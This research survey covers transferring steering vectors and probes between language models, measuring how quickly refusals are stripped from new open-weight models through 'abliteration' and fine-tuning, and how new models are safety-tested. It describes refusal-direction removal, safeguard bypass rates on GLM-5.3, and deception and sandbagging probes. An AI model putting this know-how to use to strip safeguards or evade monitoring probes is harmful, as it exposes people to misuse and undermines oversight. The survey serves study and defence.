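A steering vector or probe made for one model usually doesn't work on a new one, but the method for making it does. Anyone who still has the example texts can make a new vector in one short computation. Most of the work is finding effective settings and testing the result on unfamiliar text. Researchers can also convert an existing vector from one model to another, which has worked better for probes than for steering.

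### The mathematics, with formality as the example

Suppose a researcher wants a model to write more formally. If the average activation at the chosen layer is $\mu_F$ for formal texts ("I regret to inform you") and $\mu_I$ for informal ones ("sorry, bad news"), the steering vector is the difference between them:

$$v = \mu_F - \mu_I$$

Adding $v$ with a strength of 1 turns the average informal activation into the average formal one. A negative strength makes the writing more casual.

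The same texts also give a linear probe. For an activation of $d$ numbers, with weights $w$ and a threshold $t$, it is

$$s = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_dx_d, \qquad \text{formal if } s > t$$

The simplest probe uses the steering vector $v$ as its weights. A better probe also accounts for how texts differ within each group. Suppose one number rises with formality but also varies with the topic, while another depends only on the topic. A probe can subtract the second from the first to measure formality more accurately. Steering along the same weights would lower the second number, which has no effect on formality.

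Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured how much this matters in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. They computed a family of directions

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1} v$$

where the matrix $\Sigma$ records how the numbers vary together within each group and $I$ is the identity matrix. A small $\lambda$ corrects strongly for that variation, and a very large one leaves $v$ as it was. To keep the comparison fair, they steered with every direction just strongly enough to cause the same change in the model's predictions on neutral sentences.

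The best probes for truthfulness and sentiment scored an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for $v$. But steering towards truthfulness with the best probe direction had only 21–64% of the effect of steering with $v$. For sentiment, the best probe direction steered about as well as $v$. So a direction ported as a probe needs a separate test before anyone steers with it.

### Why a copied vector fails

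In a toy example with two numbers per activation, models A and B both represent formality, but model A uses the first number for it and model B uses the second.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average formal text | (5, 1) | (2, 6) |
| Average informal text | (1, 1) | (2, 3) |
| Steering vector | (4, 0) | (0, 3) |
| Probe | formal if the first number is above 3 | formal if the second number is above 4.5 |

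Adding A's vector to an average informal text in B changes (2, 3) to (6, 3). This triples the first number, which might stand for anything in B, and leaves the formality number at 3. A's probe also fails. It classifies everything in B as informal because the first number is 2 for both formal and informal text.

In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) copied probes between Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The two models have the same width, but the copied probes did no better than chance.

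There is at least one exception. *Turning the Spell Around* (2025) swapped safety vectors directly between Qwen2.5 14B and 32B, which also share a width. Each model did better on safety tests with the other's vector than with none, and the 14B model did better with the 32B model's vector than with its own. Nobody has explained this. The Llama and Mistral result shows that matching widths alone aren't enough, but the two Qwen models also belong to one family, so their training may have left them with partly matching coordinates.

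The usual remedy is to learn a map between the models. A researcher runs the same neutral texts through both and fits a matrix $M$ and a shift $b$ so that $h_B \approx Mh_A + b$, where $h_A$ and $h_B$ are the two models' activations. In the toy example, this map is exact:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0.75 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad b = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 2.25 \end{pmatrix}$$

The map takes A's average activation on formal text, (5, 1), to (2, 6) and its average on informal text, (1, 1), to (2, 3). A steering vector is a difference between two activations, so the map's constant shift cancels out, and the converted vector is $Mv = (0, 3)$, which equals B's own steering vector. Converting a probe requires a map from B to A. If $h_A \approx Nh_B + c$, then A's probe weights $w$ become $N^\top w$ in B. Here the new weights are (0, 4/3), and the shift $c$ moves the threshold, so the probe classifies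 a text as formal when B's second number is above 4.5.

The fit is much looser in real models. Sadeghi and Becker fitted their maps on 12,800 neutral texts. The maps accounted for 48–70% of the variance on other neutral text but only 13–47% on the texts of interest, which were about truthfulness and sentiment.

### Recomputing is quick, checking is slow

Recomputing a vector takes a few hundred labelled texts, one pass of each through the model, and some averaging. This usually takes minutes on a machine that can run the model. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (Alpman and Altun, 2026) studies conversion in detail and still recommends retraining a probe on the new model whenever the original texts are available.

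Steering settings need to be tuned again for each new model. In Sadeghi and Becker's experiments, steering strength is a fraction of the activation's length. They used a reference strength of 0.1 for Llama and Qwen but had to use a tenth of that, 0.01, for Gemma, whose activations are far larger at the chosen layer.

A loose success criterion can also make steering appear to work when it doesn't. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) tried to make Qwen2.5 1.5B lie by adding a "deception" direction to its activations. Nyoma first counted steering as successful if the answer no longer contained the correct word, and all eight answers passed. But the outputs were nonsense, such as "Harmony" instead of "Mercury". When Nyoma required a specific and plausible false answer, none of the eight passed. Subtracting the direction from a lying model's activations didn't restore the truth in any of eight cases either.

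The usual problem with a probe is its threshold. Alpman and Altun used harmless prompts from one dataset to set a threshold meant to give a 5% false-alarm rate. They tested it on XSTest, which contains unsafe prompts and safe prompts that sound dangerous. On the safe prompts, the false-alarm rate was 31% for converted probes and 27% for probes trained on the model itself (native probes). Setting the threshold on safe prompts of the same kind lowered the false-alarm rate to about 5%. At that rate, converted probes caught 81.1% of the unsafe prompts and native probes caught 86.0%.

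A new probe can also fail on new kinds of text even when the model stays the same, as Yoo and Skapars' deception probes did. Yoo and Skapars partly fixed this by splitting the activations into their main directions of variation, having a language model judge which of these seemed to represent deception in general, and training the probe on those alone. In insider-trading scenarios, this closed 78% of the gap to a probe trained directly on the target data, but it closed only 25% for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. So anyone porting a probe needs test data from several settings, which takes longer to collect than the probe takes to train.

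### Converting probes

Converting a probe makes sense when the labelled texts needed to train a new one are lost, private or owned by another company. The usual measure of success is the converted probe's above-chance score as a share of the above-chance score of a probe trained on the new model. Chance is an AUROC of 0.50, so if the new model's own probe scores 0.90 and the converted one 0.86, the share is 0.36/0.40, or 90%.

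Alpman and Altun converted probes between all 30 ordered pairs of six models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and OLMo families, each with 4 to 12 billion parameters. For each pair, they fitted a map between the models' activations on only 600 neutral sentences and restricted it to rotations, which preserve distances and angles. Simple mean-difference probes kept 94–99.5% of their above-chance score on tasks where the label depends only on the prompt, such as whether a request is unsafe, and about 86% on truthfulness.

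More flexible maps matched the neutral sentences more closely but gave worse probes. They shrink directions that vary little in neutral text, and probes need some of the information in those directions. The choice of probe involves a similar trade-off. On truthfulness, a probe with a slight correction for variation beat the mean difference in the original model (0.93 compared with 0.87) but did slightly worse after conversion.

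Probes for behaviour converted less well. Alpman and Altun trained probes to predict whether a model would change its answer to match the user's bias. Conversion lowered the AUROC from 0.78 to 0.71 for mean-difference probes and from 0.82 to 0.62 for logistic regression probes. Part of the reason is that different models change their answers on different prompts. A probe that correctly predicts when one model will do so is wrong about another where the two differ, however good the map is.

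Bakker and Louizos avoid fitting a map at all. They choose a few hundred "anchor" texts and describe every new text by the angles between its activations and those of each anchor:

$$r_i(x) = \arccos\left(\frac{g(x)\cdot g(a_i)}{\|g(x)\|\,\|g(a_i)\|}\right)$$

Here $g(x)$ joins the activations from all layers into one list, and $a_i$ is the $i$th anchor. With 300 anchors, every model gives 300 numbers per text, whatever its width, so a probe trained on one model's numbers can run on another's. Bakker and Louizos chose the source model whose probes transferred best to other known models. On average, the transferred probes kept between 85% (flagging unsafe answers) and 99% (predicting which option a model will pick in a quiz) of the above-chance score. A probe from a Llama model with one billion parameters scored 94.8 out of 100 on a 70-billion-parameter one, where a probe trained on the larger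 model itself scored 96.0.

The method also failed badly in some cases. A converted probe that predicts whether a model's solution to a mathematics problem will be correct scored 52.4 on gpt-oss-20b, where guessing scores 50. Probes trained on gpt-oss-20b itself reached about 78.5, so the information was present but the converted probe did not detect it. Quiz probes carried over to the same model very well. Discovering such a failure requires labelled data from the new model, and anyone with that data could train a new probe instead.

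Alpman and Altun also tested the anchor method on their own models and tasks, and their rotation beat it by about 0.11 AUROC with the same type of probe. Their most useful result is probably the number of labelled examples from the new model that a native probe needs to match a converted one: at most 4 on XSTest, 21 for truthfulness and 57 for the mathematics task. Labelling 57 texts takes an afternoon, so conversion saves very little unless the right texts are impossible to get.

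Probes carry over more easily from a base model to versions of the same model with further training. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested base-model probes that detect requests a model should refuse on instruction-tuned versions and on versions trained to imitate DeepSeek R1's reasoning. Accuracy stayed similar in all four Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. The Gemma 4 sparse autoencoders (SAEs), by contrast, failed on the instruction-tuned model. The two results are compatible because an SAE has to reproduce the whole activation, while a probe only has to rank texts correctly along one direction. The angle between the two models' own safety directions poorly predicted whether a probe still worked, so there seems to be no substitute for testing the probe.

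Safety researchers would most like to transfer deception probes, but the evidence that these carry over is weaker. Nyoma trained deception probes on Qwen2.5 1.5B, Phi-3-mini and SmolLM2 1.7B, using angles to 48 anchors, and tested each probe on the other two models. The mean AUROC was 0.933. But the lies came from role-play prompts, which were longer than the honest ones. When Nyoma padded the honest prompts to the same length, the probes still worked between Qwen and SmolLM2, at 0.87 to 0.90, but scores for the pairs with Phi-3 fell sharply. The score from Qwen to Phi-3 dropped from 0.96 to nearly 0, meaning the probe ranked almost every honest answer as more deceptive than the lies. Phi-3 reacts unusually strongly to the padding, so the drop may be an artifact of the control. The experiment also used only 24 facts, small models and lies told on instruction, so it doesn't show that deception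 probes transfer between models in general.

### Converting steering vectors

Steering vectors lose more than probes when converted for a new model. Sadeghi and Becker converted both between three models from different families. Converted probes kept 81–91% of their above-chance score in all twelve combinations of model pair and concept. Converted mean-difference vectors had 44–93% of the effect of the new model's own vector, and they kept less than the probe in eleven of the twelve. The gap was wider for a vector that makes a model admit it doesn't know an answer, which kept 30–79% of its effect while the matching probe kept 89–96%. The probe and steering percentages measure different things, and some of the loss may come from the maps used for conversion. Still, Alpman and Altun saw the same pattern. In their preliminary experiments, writing rotated activations back into the new model failed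 the criteria they had set in advance.

Converting steering vectors between models in the same family gives mixed results. Chen and colleagues made vectors in Gemma 2 2B that switch its answers from English to another language, then converted them for use in Gemma 2 9B. The table shows how many of the 9B model's answers to 163 English prompts were in the target language.

| Target language | 9B model's own vector | Vector converted from the 2B model |
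|---|---|---|
| German | 85% | 83% |
| Spanish | 80% | 69% |
| Swedish | 79% | 31% |
| Greek | 87% | 4% |
| French | 9% | 69% |
| Italian | 7% | 56% |

Averaged over all 20 languages, the 9B model's own vectors worked 32% of the time and the converted ones 22%, or about two-thirds as often. Hardly any single language was close to that ratio, and in 12 of the 20 the converted vector worked less than 5% of the time. Vectors for languages that are common on the web converted better, probably because Chen and colleagues fitted the map on web text.

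A freshly computed vector can also fail. In the French and Italian rows, the converted vectors beat the native ones by a wide margin, although the 2B model's own French vector had worked 83% of the time. Something was evidently wrong with the 9B model's native vectors, or with the strength at which Chen and colleagues applied them.

Vectors for following formatting instructions converted less well than those for languages. Chen and colleagues suspect this is because they computed the formatting vectors at the end of a chat prompt, next to the special markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. They had trained their map on ordinary web text, which doesn't contain those markers. The training data for a chat model's map should therefore include chats, as it did for the instruction-tuned models in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (Bello, Das and colleagues, 2025).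 That paper also converted vectors from Gemma 2 2B to 9B. On most of its multiple-choice tasks, the converted vector's effect on the larger model's answers correlated closely with the effect of the larger model's own vector.

A map between models can also be fitted on their unembedding vectors instead of their activations. These are fixed lists of numbers, one per token, that a model uses to turn its last activation into a prediction. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) used such a map to transfer steering vectors from the 1B and 3B Llama 3 models to the 8B one, and in most cases they had similar effects to the originals. In the largest-scale transfer so far, *PRISM* (Bonás, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) took directions that affect harmful tool use in Llama 3.1 8B and converted them for the 70B model.

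These successes within model families are weak evidence that a steering vector will work on a new release from a different developer, which is the case that matters when somebody wants a tool for that release quickly. It is safer to recompute the vector for the new model.

### Replications on open models

Averaging examples and taking the difference between the means is a sensible first way to get steering vectors for a new model, and it doesn't require a trained SAE. SAEs had seemed a better source because each feature is a ready-made direction, but in 2025 a Stanford team published AxBench under the title "Steering LLMs? Even Simple Baselines Outperform Sparse Autoencoders". The difference between means was one of its strong baselines, and later work has mostly supported it. Sadeghi and Becker found no direction that clearly beat it for truthfulness. For sentiment, an intermediate direction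 was 27–56% stronger, but the advantage disappeared in two models and shrank in the third when they computed the vectors from the same kind of text that they steered.

SAEs are still useful when nobody knows in advance which direction to look for. Arditi and Chen used them to reproduce the "misaligned persona" result, in which features linked to a harmful character affect how a model behaves. They used two open models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, with SAEs at seven layers of each, from layer 3 to layer 27. Neuronpedia put the features online in November 2025, about 16 months after Llama 3.1 was released. Visitors could use them to steer the Llama model. The site's examples all come from that model, and they show that a feature can change its behaviour but not how often it does.

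The Assistant Axis, by Lu and colleagues in Anthropic's fellowship programme, uses a single direction for both monitoring and control. The direction runs between the model's usual assistant character and other characters it can adopt. Software measures where a conversation lies along this axis and uses "activation capping" to limit how far the activations can drift from the assistant end. Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*, announced a public demo on a 70B Llama model. They describe the capped model as less harmful and less likely to flatter users, but "not unbreakable", and they invite people to attack it. The best test of such a claim would measure how often attacks succeed and how much capping worsens ordinary answers.

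In *REINS*, Ding, Xu and colleagues (2026) go further than a demo, building the whole chain of tools for a new model, Qwen3.5, to strengthen its refusals. They first trained their own SAEs for every layer of the 2B and 4B base models. According to the release page, *REINS-SAE*, each SAE was trained on 350 million tokens, including 50 million from safety datasets. By comparison, a steering vector needs a few hundred examples. The SAEs' average reconstruction error was 9.5% for the 2B model and 11% for the 4B model, and fewer than 1% of features never fired.

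The steering suppresses 12 features linked to harmful content, in layer 14 and above. It also adds two refusal features at a strength of 5.5, but only over the first eight tokens of the answer, where a model usually commits to refusing or complying. Ding and colleagues tried a range of settings to find ones strong enough to have an effect without making the text collapse, then kept them fixed for the main tests and for tests on outside data. Another version steers only when the prompt triggers it.

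Rival methods had trouble because Qwen3.5 rarely refused anything in the calibration data. One of them, CorrSteer, looks for features that are active when the model refuses, so it had few examples to use. The same problem will recur with any new model that rarely refuses. The three rivals for which Ding and colleagues list settings all use SAEs, so beating them wouldn't show whether a plain mean difference would have done as well, which is the question AxBench raised. Ding and colleagues published their paper in August 2026, between 167 and 197 days after Qwen3.5 came out.

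### Techniques from closed laboratories

Anthropic does not release the weights of its main models, but it has supported versions of its techniques for open-weight models. The Assistant Axis demo came with a paper and code and ran on an open model from the start, so the lag between the method's publication and its use on an open model was close to zero.

Natural Language Autoencoders, also from Anthropic, translate activations into ordinary sentences, so a person can read what a layer represents without interpreting features one by one. Neuronpedia hosts versions for Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, in files last changed on 30 April and 5 May 2026. These files are compressed copies, so the originals may be slightly older. Each translator is a language model about as large as the one it describes. Porting the method to a new model therefore takes far more computation than calculating a few averages,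 and small groups will struggle to do it for a large model.

The open models were old by the time these tools reached them.

| Technique | Open model and its release | Open version | Model's age in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant Axis | Llama 3.3 70B, 6 December 2024 | 28 January 2026 | 418 |
| Natural Language Autoencoder | Gemma 3 27B, 12 March 2025 | 30 April 2026 | 414 |
| Natural Language Autoencoder | Llama 3.3 70B, 6 December 2024 | 5 May 2026 | 515 |

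The first row assumes that the demo's "Llama 70B" is Llama 3.3, the only 70B Llama on Neuronpedia's list. Most of the time counted in these ages passed before the techniques existed, so the ages don't measure method lag, but they do show which models get a new technique first. Google had released Gemma 4 four weeks before the date on the Gemma 3 file, but the translator was still for Gemma 3. Even when the method lag is short, anyone who wants the technique on a current model may wait a long time.

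The Jacobian Lens, a newer technique from Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, gives each word a direction in the model's activations. Adding that direction pushes the model towards the word. The lens probably appeared between May and October 2026, because Neuronpedia places it above the Natural Language Autoencoders in a list that runs roughly from newest to oldest. By November, outside researchers had built on it. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) fitted a rotation between two models' word directions on one set of concepts, then used it to steer the second model towards concepts left out of the fit. It compared the results with random directions and deliberately mismatched rotations. The receiving models included image classifiers, and according to the paper's title, language and vision models "agree approximately up to a rotation". If the lens did come out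 after April, outside researchers were running new experiments with a closed laboratory's technique within about seven months.

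## How soon are a new model's refusals removed?

Altered versions of a new model that no longer refuse most harmful requests can appear within days of its release. The Chinese developer Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 on 28 August 2026, and three days later an American start-up was selling access to an altered version. By comparison, the first sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for this year's main models took up to about six weeks. The usual lag for altered models is uncertain, because the large studies count them without measuring how long after release each one appeared.

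### From a research finding to an automated tool

At first, people mostly removed a model's refusals by training it further, which was already fairly cheap. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) cites a team that removed most of the protections from a 70-billion-parameter model for under $200.

A second approach came out of interpretability research. In June 2024, Andy Arditi and his colleagues published *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They found that one direction in a model's activations largely determines whether it refuses a request, and that removing this direction makes the model refuse much less often. Their experiments used open-weight models, so the method lag was zero. The approach needs no further training, and hobbyists soon took it up under the name "abliteration".

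For more than a year, removing refusals required someone who understood how language models work internally. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the research firm 10a Labs, reports that this changed in November 2025, after a developer released a free tool that automates the work. The tool can finish in a few minutes, according to WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a story by the American broadcaster NPR. 10a Labs found no models made with the tool in October 2025 and 132 in November, more than half of that month's new altered models.

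The tool's developer told NPR that he objects to a handful of companies deciding what is acceptable for a model to answer. Somebody with this motive and an ordinary computer can remove a model's refusals without the grant or company research plans that porting an SAE often depends on.

### What 10a Labs counted

10a Labs searched Hugging Face for repositories (pages that host a model's files) published between January 2024 and early March 2026. It used 43 search terms that strongly suggest an altered model and 12 that do so only in context, including terms in Chinese and Japanese. It also checked everything published by 15 producers already known to be prolific. The search found 17,727 candidates.

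OpenAI's GPT-5 then sorted the candidates into five classes. About 30% were false positives. The other 12,360 were 3,471 original altered models, 8,164 compressed copies, 547 merges of altered models with others, and 178 datasets for making a model harmful. An "original" is a model whose safety behaviour the uploader has changed. A compressed copy is an existing altered model that someone has repackaged, usually at lower numerical precision, to run on consumer hardware.

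People published about 89 originals a month in the 22 months before the automated tool, and about 338 a month, nearly four times as many, in the four and a half months after it. The tool probably caused much of this increase, but perhaps not all of it. It accounted for 54% of new originals in early 2026, or roughly 180 a month at the average rate. The remaining 150 or more a month, which have no clear link to the tool, are still well above the earlier rate of 89.

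Some of those may have been made with the tool but not labeled. Across the whole period, 21% of originals gave no indication of how they were altered, and another 17% listed abliteration but no specific tool. Production may also have been rising already, which a 22-month average would not show. And a search in 2026 can't find repositories deleted in 2024 or 2025, so it may undercount the early months.

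At least 1,055 accounts published originals, compared with about 640 before the tool. Of these accounts, 61% published only one model, and 22 accounts made 31% of all originals. The tool seems to have attracted new people and kept people involved. Of the accounts that used it, 48.7% stopped after one model, compared with 69–75% of those that relied on further training.

Three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies, and one of them made 36% on its own. That account takes requests from the public, so what it copies depends on what users want as well as on what producers release. Each original has 2.4 copies on average, but the number varies widely. Other accounts made about 1,800 copies of one producer's 192 originals, or more than nine per original.

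Only 24% of the people who produce altered models also make compressed copies. The wait for an altered model that runs on a laptop therefore often includes both the time until somebody makes the original and the time until somebody else compresses it.

The altered models are mostly small versions of popular ones. About 41% of the entries have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, a size that many home computers can run. Llama and Qwen models each make up roughly 30% of the total. The counts are therefore weak evidence of how quickly people alter the largest new models, which few people can run.

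10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, that use or recommend an altered model. New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. The growth sped up in mid-2025, several months before the automated tool came out. 10a Labs links the faster growth to a separate service that had made altered models easy to install, and 43% of the applications mention that service in their documentation. So a larger supply of altered models doesn't by itself explain the rise in their use. 10a Labs classified 25% of the applications as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous, meaning they could serve legitimate or harmful purposes.

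The main weakness of all these figures is that their error rate is unknown. GPT-5 classified each repository once, and 10a Labs didn't compare GPT-5's classifications with human labels. The figures also count repositories, so they can count the same weights more than once. They leave out private copies and other hosting sites, including the Chinese site ModelScope.

### Why the counts differ

Sokhansanj also searched Hugging Face for keywords and found 8,608 repositories by October 2025. That total includes compressed copies, since more than half of the models were in a format designed for consumer hardware. It may also include models made for storytelling, because the keywords included "roleplay" and "unlock".

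Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, identified 11,598 uncensored models as of July 2025. They started with 17,104 candidates and built a graph linking each model to the models and datasets it came from. A classifier then labelled each model based partly on those links. For example, a model trained on data with all the refusals removed is probably uncensored, even if its page doesn't mention it.

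This total includes copies and merges. It also includes models that nobody altered, because Lin and colleagues were looking for any model without proper safeguards. The most downloaded model on their list is Mistral-7B-v0.1, a base model that its developer released without safeguards. Counting it makes sense in a study of what criminals can use, but it isn't an example of refusals being removed.

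Lin and colleagues also give a rough idea of how far to trust the other counts. On models whose status they already knew, their classifier was right 98.9% of the time, compared with 74.2% for matching keywords and 85.4% for asking a language model to judge each model's description. 10a Labs used a method similar to the last one, with GPT-5 as the judge. If GPT-5 made mistakes at the same rate, it would have misclassified about one in seven of the 17,727 candidates. It may well have done better, since Lin and colleagues used the older Llama 3.3 70B.

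Two news reports give smaller totals because they count only altered models that their uploaders labeled as such. WYSU reports over 6,000 abliterated models on Hugging Face in 2026, compared with about 600 in 2024, but doesn't explicitly give a source for the 6,000 figure. It credits NCITE, a counterterrorism research consortium in Nebraska supported by the US Department of Homeland Security, with finding that abliterated models now outnumber those altered in other ways. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports more than 6,500 models in July under three common labels for altered models.

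| Source | Number | What it includes | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10a Labs | 3,471 | Original altered models only | January 2024 to early March 2026 |
| 10a Labs | 12,360 | Originals, copies, merges and datasets | January 2024 to early March 2026 |
| Sokhansanj | 8,608 | Repositories matching broad keywords, including copies | Up to October 2025 |
| Lin and colleagues | 11,598 | Models without proper safeguards, including copies, merges and some base models | March 2022 to July 2025 |
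| WYSU | Over 6,000 | Abliterated models | 2026 |
| Stokel-Walker | Over 6,500 | Models with any of three labels | July 2026 |

Copies account for most of the gap between 3,471 and the larger totals. With copies included, 10a Labs and Lin and colleagues arrive at similar numbers, although this is partly a coincidence because they cover different periods and count different things. The originals matter most for measuring speed, because copies can only come after them.

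### Days since release

Dated cases show the lag more directly, and GLM-5.3 is the best documented. Z.ai announced it on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company wanted two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls. The weights went online on 28 August, according to Cornelißen's *GLM-5.3* (2026).

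The Palo Alto start-up Abliteration launched its altered version on Monday 31 August, 17 days after the announcement. Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* covered the launch. The availability lag was therefore at most three days, and possibly less, because someone else may have published an altered copy first. Any changes Z.ai made during its two weeks of extra work did not delay the altered version for long.

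Customers use this commercial service through a web browser or a programming interface, according to SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*, so they don't need to run the model themselves. Cornelißen puts the minimum requirement for running GLM-5.3 at 217 GB, far more than an ordinary computer can handle. Altered copies for download also exist, but the evidence is less precise about when they appeared. Hugging Face took one down in early October, according to Stokel-Walker, so it was online within about six weeks of the model's release. Others were still on the site in November.

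The date of the first altered copy matters less when the original model refuses unreliably, because someone who wants harmful answers may not need to wait for that copy. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, a study from Anthropic, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64–100% of simulated attacks.

Wright (2026) reports in *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI‘* that the same start-up launched an altered version of a DeepSeek model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017, on 23 October 2026. If the last four digits of the name stand for 17 October, the lag was about six days, but Wright doesn't give the original's release date. By 11 November, Stokel-Walker had also found an uploader advertising an unrestricted version of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1. Neuronpedia's October list had no SAE for Kimi K3,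 the predecessor of that model. The advertisement suggests that people try to remove refusals even from models too large for most interpretability researchers to study, though it doesn't prove that the altered model works.

These cases probably make refusal removal look faster than it usually is. Two of them involve one company, which has a commercial reason to be quick, and reporters are unlikely to write about a model that nobody has altered. A fairer measure would be the share of all new models that somebody has altered within a set number of days. Much of the data for this already exists. 10a Labs recorded when each repository appeared, and the origin of the underlying model is unknown for only 6.3% of the repositories. Somebody would still have to match each altered model to the exact release it came from and calculate the time between the two.

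One account used the automated tool on models from 72 families in 79 days, or nearly one family a day. This suggests that altering a model of ordinary size rarely takes long once somebody has decided to do it. It doesn't show how soon after release the models were altered, because many of them may have been old.

### Do the altered models work?

Sokhansanj tested 20 altered models on unsafe requests, such as writing election disinformation or helping with crimes. The altered models complied with 80.0% of requests on average, compared with 19.2% for unaltered models. (10a Labs quotes an earlier version of the study, which put the figure for altered models at 74.1%.) Size made little difference to how well the alteration worked, and some models with 14 billion parameters complied as often as models with 70 billion.

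Lin and colleagues got a lower figure than Sokhansanj. The models they had identified as uncensored answered 69.3% of 55 harmful requests, compared with 23.1% for ordinary models. The rate varied by subject, from 40% for adult content to 89% for malware. The two studies used different models and requests, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but both found that many supposedly uncensored models still refuse a fair share of harmful requests.

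Lin and colleagues counted an answer as compliance if it contained none of 227 typical refusal phrases, so even gibberish would count. But they also had two language models rate how harmful the answers were from 1 to 5. The uncensored models' answers averaged above 4 and the ordinary models' below 2, so most of the uncensored models' answers must have had real content.

Makers of altered models tend to report better results than independent researchers do. One uploader puts the refusal rate of an altered GLM-5.3 at 7.5%, according to Stokel-Walker, and 10a Labs relays a figure of 2.2% for a model that a commercial service commissioned. Such low rates are plausible, since GLM-5.3 complied with every harmful request in one set of tests after the Anthropic team removed its restrictions for a study. Still, the uploader's 7.5% comes from its own tests, and a maker can choose requests that suit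 its model. Some of the remaining refusals are deliberate. The Palo Alto start-up told Gizmodo that its models won't write descriptions of child sexual abuse or self-harm.

The best evidence on lost ability is *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025). They removed the refusals from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models of several sizes, using both further training and abliteration, and compared each altered model with its original. The original Llama models typically complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests, while the altered ones complied with up to 95%.

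Dombrowski and colleagues measured the Llama models' quality by asking them 100 harmless trivia questions and having Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, grade the answers. After further training, the answers typically scored 10 to 30 percentage points below the original model's, with smaller losses in larger models. After abliteration, they scored about the same as the original's. Abliteration, the newer method, is quicker than further training and, at least on this test, less damaging.

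The loss from further training didn't show up in multiple-choice tests, where the altered models did about as well as the originals. The models apparently kept their ability to pick the right answer better than their ability to write a good one. Testing an altered model only with multiple-choice questions could therefore miss real damage.

A hundred trivia questions are also weak evidence that abliteration does no harm. A loss of a few points could easily go unnoticed in so small a test, and short factual answers don't test long reasoning, programming or work with tools. Dombrowski and colleagues did not manage to apply abliteration to the largest Llama model, with 405 billion parameters, so their results for the method stop at about 70 billion. The Palo Alto start-up advertises that GLM-5.3's reasoning, coding and work as an agent "carry over unchanged" in its altered version, but the trivia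 results can't confirm that for such a different model.

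## How soon are new models tested for safety, and how well?

The first test scores for a major open-weight model usually come out within days of its release. When the US government has assessed a recent model, it has published the results within about five weeks. Most of these tests measure what the model can do. Fewer measure how well it resists misuse, and hardly any cover versions whose refusals have been removed, although such versions can be on sale within days.

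### Running old tests on a new model

An evaluation harness only has to send a model prompts and receive its answers. EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness and the UK institute's Inspect can load a model's weights directly, usually through the standard Transformers library, or send prompts to a server program such as vLLM. Because vLLM accepts requests in the format of OpenAI's paid interface, a harness can treat almost any model the same way. Most of the work specific to a new model happens in Transformers and vLLM, and Z.ai's Hugging Face page for GLM-5.3 gives ready-made commands for both.

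A harness therefore seldom needs its own update, and in practice it supports a new model once the serving software does. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the government, ran much of its assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in Inspect and finished 22 days after the model's release, so Inspect supported the model within that time.

Testers still have to configure several settings by hand. A chat model needs special markers around each turn of a conversation. The developer supplies a template that adds them, but the tester has to apply it and choose its options. A model tested without the template may score low for that reason alone. GLM-5.3's template has an option that, judging by its name, clears the model's earlier reasoning from the conversation. It is off by default, and Z.ai recommends turning it on for chats, according to the notes that Interfaze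 reproduces.

Reasoning length is another common source of error. GLM-5.3 reasons in writing before it answers, and users can set the effort to low, high or max. Any other value, such as "medium", selects max, so a tester can easily run a different test than intended. Z.ai allowed up to 163,840 tokens of output when it gave the model tools and ran Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. A harness limited to a few thousand tokens would cut off many answers before the model finished reasoning and mark them wrong.

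Tests of tool use need a program that lets the model choose an action, shows it the result and asks for the next action. Inspect includes one. The tester also has to decide when to stop. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) sets most of these limits in "weighted tokens":

$$W = O + 0.23\,U + 0.02\,T$$

Here $O$ is the number of tokens the model writes, $U$ the number of unique tokens it reads and $T$ the total it reads, including text the program resends at every step. An agent that writes 200,000 tokens and reads 300,000 unique ones, or 10 million counting repeats, uses 200,000 + 69,000 + 200,000 = 469,000, just under the 500,000 that CAISI allowed for each task in SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark in which models try to fix reported faults in real software.

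Test scores can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to a model's ability. For its mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai that asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence level. Without it, scores were 5–10% lower. The five models CAISI compared scored within four percentage points of one another on each test, so leaving out the prompt could have moved GLM-5.2 from level with the best to clearly last.

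CAISI checked its setup by reproducing Z.ai's own scores on two public tests, one in science and one in mathematics. This check is useful for anyone running a harness on an unfamiliar model, because a large mismatch suggests a fault in the setup. It is weaker evidence that the setup works for long tasks with tools, which have more settings to get wrong.

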